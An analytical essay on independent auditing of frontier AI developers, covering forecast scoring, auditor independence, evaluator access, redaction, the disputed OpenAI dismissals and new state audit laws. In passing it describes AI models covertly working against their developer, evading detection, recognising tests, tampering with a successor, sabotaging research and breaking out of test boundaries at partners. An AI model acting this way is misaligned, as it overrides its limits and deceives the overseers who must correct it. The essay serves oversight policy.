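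AI reviewers could adapt the idea of probation by examining the lowest-ranked tenth of systems more deeply instead of failing them. In the example with two defective systems, the eight sound systems examined would lose some time but could still pass. Reviewers could no longer pass every system on the first review, but a defective system that they ranked highly would still avoid the deeper examination.

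### Scoring assessments against later incidents

Once a model is in use, assessors can score their earlier forecasts about it against what happened. They might forecast the probability that the model will gain unauthorised access to an outside system within a year, and someone else would record whether it did.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an incident counts as 1 and no incident as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose 4 of 20 models have an incident:

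| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1% for every model | 0.196 |
| 20% for every model | 0.160 |
| 60% for the four models with incidents, 10% for the others | 0.040 |

The first assessor in effect passes every model with great confidence, and gets the worst score. The second is right about how common incidents are but can't tell the models apart. Only the third gives readers a reason to trust one model more than another.

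The scores are fair only if people look equally hard for incidents in every model. Assessors could forecast incidents per million sessions to allow for differences in use.

If a correct warning leads a developer to repair a model, the repair can prevent the predicted incident and make the warning look mistaken. The assessor should make a new forecast for the repaired version, and the developer should keep a copy of the original. Another team could then test both versions in isolation to see whether the original had the fault and whether the repair worked.

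There will be too few catastrophes, if any, to score assessors' predictions against. Assessors can be scored on lesser incidents instead, but skill at predicting break-ins doesn't guarantee skill at predicting catastrophes. The scoring also has to cover every assessment, because an assessor who publishes only the forecasts that came true will seem accurate whatever the real error rate.

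## Audit rules: who chooses, pays, sees and publishes

A developer can weaken even a well-designed test by choosing a lenient auditor, withholding relevant records or editing the report. Companies and American states adopted several rules about this in the second half of 2026, but by December there was little experience of how they work. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. California has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approved auditors, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Most of the evidence on such rules therefore comes from other industries.

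### Choice and payment

Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. OpenAI picked all four organisations in its November agreements: Apollo Research and METR, which test models for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams in many cases. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

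Developers often pay for evaluations too. According to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's earlier testing programme, OpenAI offers assessors money or subsidised computing and doesn't tie payment to the results. This removes the most direct incentive to pass a model, but assessors who want to be invited back still have a reason to be lenient.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer for access, even if it takes no money from it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluations between April 2025 and September 2026, five of them in partnership with the developer. The sixth covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. A developer that disliked a report could refuse early access next time, and the evaluator would lose the work.

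Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says this looks like contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a model is poorly placed to judge the result independently.

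The best evidence for a different arrangement is the Gujarat experiment, which assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, rechecked their work and rewarded accurate reports with extra pay. Together, these measures cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. No AI audit scheme seems to have adopted all four. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute come closest on payment, since taxpayers fund them, but developers still largely decide which unreleased models they can test.

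Random assignment requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because a role missing from the audit team can't be audited (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). If only three teams qualify and two are excluded because they recently worked for the developer, only one remains and the assignment can't be random.

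A shared fund would be easier to set up because it doesn't need a large pool of auditors. Developers could pay into it according to their size, and a public body could hire the auditors. But the Gujarat experiment didn't test a shared fund separately from other changes, and there are too few frontier developers for another experiment of that size.

### Access

Outside evaluators have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't examine. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not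 have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

In June, after OpenAI had shared records of misbehaviour by its GPT-5.6 Sol model, METR (2026) said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Finding out whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

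In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements, which thezvi quotes at length, give them much less:

| Evaluator | What it will assess | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, relevant training data and code, monitoring records, approved staff; six people for four months |
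| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, some staff; about six weeks |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internal activity | Internal models and systems, with its own tools |

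METR can decide what to look for within its one training run, so it could find a fault that OpenAI hadn't thought of. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also study how test results affect decisions to release models.

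Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

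Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

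A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety when the auditor's scope is limited. Suppose reviewer A from the first section, who catches 60% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, can examine only half of the places where faults arise. If A flags systems with faults in the unexamined half no more often than safe ones, A catches only 32.5% of unsafe systems overall. A pass then lowers the estimated probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to 7.3%, compared with 4.5% under full access. Readers can adjust for this only if they know what the auditor didn't examine.

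But more access doesn't guarantee better detection. Redwood Research's auditors had complete research records and still did little better than chance at recognising sabotage. The team from METR and Redwood that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Chiodo argues that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

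Working inside the company can also change what auditors see and how they judge it. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce in which models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI laboratory. The average effect was small, but evaluators who use staff accounts should also test models under other identities. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls seating auditors among the developer's staff a recipe for "cultural capture", because they may come to think like the people they are judging.

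Developers have a real security reason to limit evaluators' access. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended test boundaries at two outside testing partners, and the break-ins by Anthropic's models began with a partner's configuration error. These incidents are reasons to control where evaluators run dangerous tests, but they have little bearing on whether an evaluator may interview an engineer or read old messages on a company computer. The main risk in those cases is a leak of secrets.

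Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. News reports differ on whether Anthropic has delivered this. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* says Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access, while TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* describes OpenAI as apparently the first company to act on the idea. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report suggest that access varied by subject. METR had wide access for its work on automated research, but judged the section on misalignment from the company's internal report alone.

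### Publication

Both companies promise not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's proposal would let it redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

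The rule for interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but readers may not learn what the employee said. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although those include the models most likely to cause trouble before release.

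Withholding a whole report distorts the meaning of the published reports less than softening it does. Suppose reviewer A examines every system once, and developers withhold half of the reports that contain a flag. A published pass still has a likelihood ratio of 0.42, because no passes are withheld. A missing report has a ratio of 12, so for readers who know the audit took place, it is as strong a sign of danger as a flag. If the developers instead have half of the flags rewritten as passes, a pass has a ratio of 0.72 and lowers a 10% estimate of danger only to 7.4%.

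This is a good reason to announce every audit before it starts. OpenAI has named its four evaluators, so outsiders will notice if one of them never reports. Outsiders can't notice a missing report if a developer starts several audits quietly and announces only the one that went well.

Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redactions to follow political and commercial interests. Their worry is reasonable, but an unredacted report could explain how to exploit a dangerous model. An opinion article in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The developer could correct errors, and the public version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. Neither company's published terms seem to include such a reviewer.

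Outside evaluators can publish unwelcome findings, as METR did in its November criticism of Anthropic's public report and its work on the Hugging Face attack. These examples can't show how often developers persuade evaluators to soften a finding.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

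Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

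OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it agrees with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

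The two accounts agree that contact with outside evaluators played some part in the dismissals, but disagree about whether it broke a rule and whether it was the real reason. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. One of the researchers' fears has not come true, since OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may tell evaluators less. Written rules on what staff may share, and an outside body to hear disputes, would reduce this problem.

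### Who may call themselves an auditor

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first American state laws on who may audit AI. The first, AB 1405, makes auditors register with the state's Government Operations Agency. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of whether a company's AI controls meet state law without registering. A law firm's summary on Mondaq sets out the main conditions:

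- Auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had been responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer during the previous 12 months.
- Each report must describe its scope, results, limitations and remedies for any deficiencies, and auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years.

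These rules would stop a firm from designing a developer's safety controls and then approving them. But the developer can still choose and pay its auditor, so the usual conflict of interest remains. Gujarat's auditors also worked under formal safeguards, which didn't prevent false reports.

The 12-month rule also covers only people who move from a developer to an auditor, not those who move the other way. An auditor who hopes for a job at the developer may be lenient too. Moves to developers are common in AI policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's earlier AI safety law, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. This isn't evidence that the report is biased, but an audit would raise more suspicion if the auditor joined the client within months of passing it.

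The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show that they know how to assess AI risks. They must also report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence. The state can let them reuse audits done for similar standards, including SOC 2, after checking for gaps. Reusing audits saves money, but the allegations against Delve concerned SOC 2 reports, so the state would need to check the evidence behind a report before accepting it.

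Neither law requires developers to have an audit. In his executive order of 18 September, Newsom brought forward much of the timetable and asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, such as placing approved auditors inside AI companies. No organisation can be approved until the state sets its criteria, which it must do by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two different deadlines for opening the register, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027.

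Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). A developer that expects a bad result therefore can't skip the audit. Virginia has so far only asked a commission to study how to license auditors.

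The voluntary White House accord of 29 September asks the companies that signed it to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but her objection is plausible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already presents its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord.

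Desai warns that stricter qualifications could leave smaller developers unable to afford an audit. Such qualifications could also shrink an already small pool of auditors, and the paperwork may favour accounting firms over technical specialists. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants in good standing as already meeting some of its requirements on independence and reporting. Accountants are good at checking whether a company followed its procedures, but their licence is no evidence that they can find a hidden tendency in a model.

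### Assurance levels

In 2026, AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, proposed a scale for how thorough an audit is. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. All four require access to information that isn't public. AVERI argues that publishing more documents can't replace that access, because many details about safety and security are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

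The scale would help readers tell apart audits that now share a name. OpenAI's November agreements probably rank near the bottom, because they cover short periods and OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators see. A developer that advertised such agreements as a full independent audit would have to explain their low rank.

But the levels describe how an audit is done, and a thorough procedure can still miss most faults. An auditor with continuous access might find 30% of planted defects, while one with a month's access and better tools finds 60%. The first audit would have the higher level, but passing it would be less informative. Auditors should publish the level together with how often they detect planted defects and how often they raise false alarms on clean models. AAL-4 especially needs such a test, because nobody can confirm that an audit withstands deception without trying to deceive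 the auditors.

### After a bad result

An audit can correct a fault only if someone acts on the finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. OpenAI's agreements don't appear to commit it to delaying or restricting a model after a bad finding, but a committee of its board can delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's governance, quotes committee member Zico Kolter as saying that the committee had formally requested two delays. The details are not public, so these requests don't show that outside findings would lead to the same response.

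The White House accord leaves repairs to the company's internal teams, with an independent board committee overseeing them. In California, an audit report must list remedies, but the main sanctions apply to auditors. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 also gives developers a legal incentive to have an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the developer's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts will have to decide what this means. If they give developers much credit simply for having an audit, developers will want the cheapest one. If they look at what the auditor examined and whether the developer fixed the problems the auditor found, a careful audit will be worth more than a lenient one. A company that expects a bad result can still skip the audit, as employers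 seem to have done under New York's hiring law.

Heavier penalties for failing an audit could make developers take findings more seriously, but they could also make auditors more reluctant to report problems, as seems to have happened with evaluators in American schools when the consequences were serious. A regulator could start with a mild response, such as a deadline for repairs and a retest, and restrict the model only if the fault remains. It could reserve the heaviest penalties for hiding a finding, since those penalties give an honest auditor no reason to be lenient.

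Someone also has to check the auditors' work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does for audits of American public companies. California's agency can investigate alleged violations, but only after somebody notices one, and a developer that has passed a lenient audit won't report it. A regulator would learn more by repeating randomly chosen audits or by planting faults to see whether auditors find them.

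The evidence for these rules is uneven, and little of it comes from AI:

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fees, repeat checks and accuracy pay | Auditors please the client who hires them | Strong as a package for pollution audits; untested for AI |
| Limits on conflicts of interest | Auditors judge their own work or a recent employer | Weak; similar safeguards did not prevent false reports in Gujarat |
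| Access to training records and staff | Faults that don't show in the finished model | Good that some faults require it; weak that auditors given access will find them |
| A right to publish unfavourable conclusions | Developers suppress or soften findings | Limited; METR has published unwelcome findings, but nobody has compared drafts with final reports |
| Protection for staff who talk to evaluators | Employees withhold what they know | Weak; the OpenAI dismissals are disputed |
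| Registration and accreditation | Unqualified auditors | Weak; no evidence that either raises detection rates |
| Assurance levels | Readers mistake a narrow audit for a thorough one | Untested |
| Mandatory audits | Developers that expect a bad result avoid review | Moderate; few employers posted audits when they could decide whether the law applied |
| Set consequences for a bad result | Developers ignore findings | Mixed; the worst polluters cleaned up, but school evaluators gave fewer low ratings when more was at stake |
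| Inspection of auditors | Careless or false audits | Moderate; inspectors find many deficiencies, but their effect on audit quality is harder to establish |
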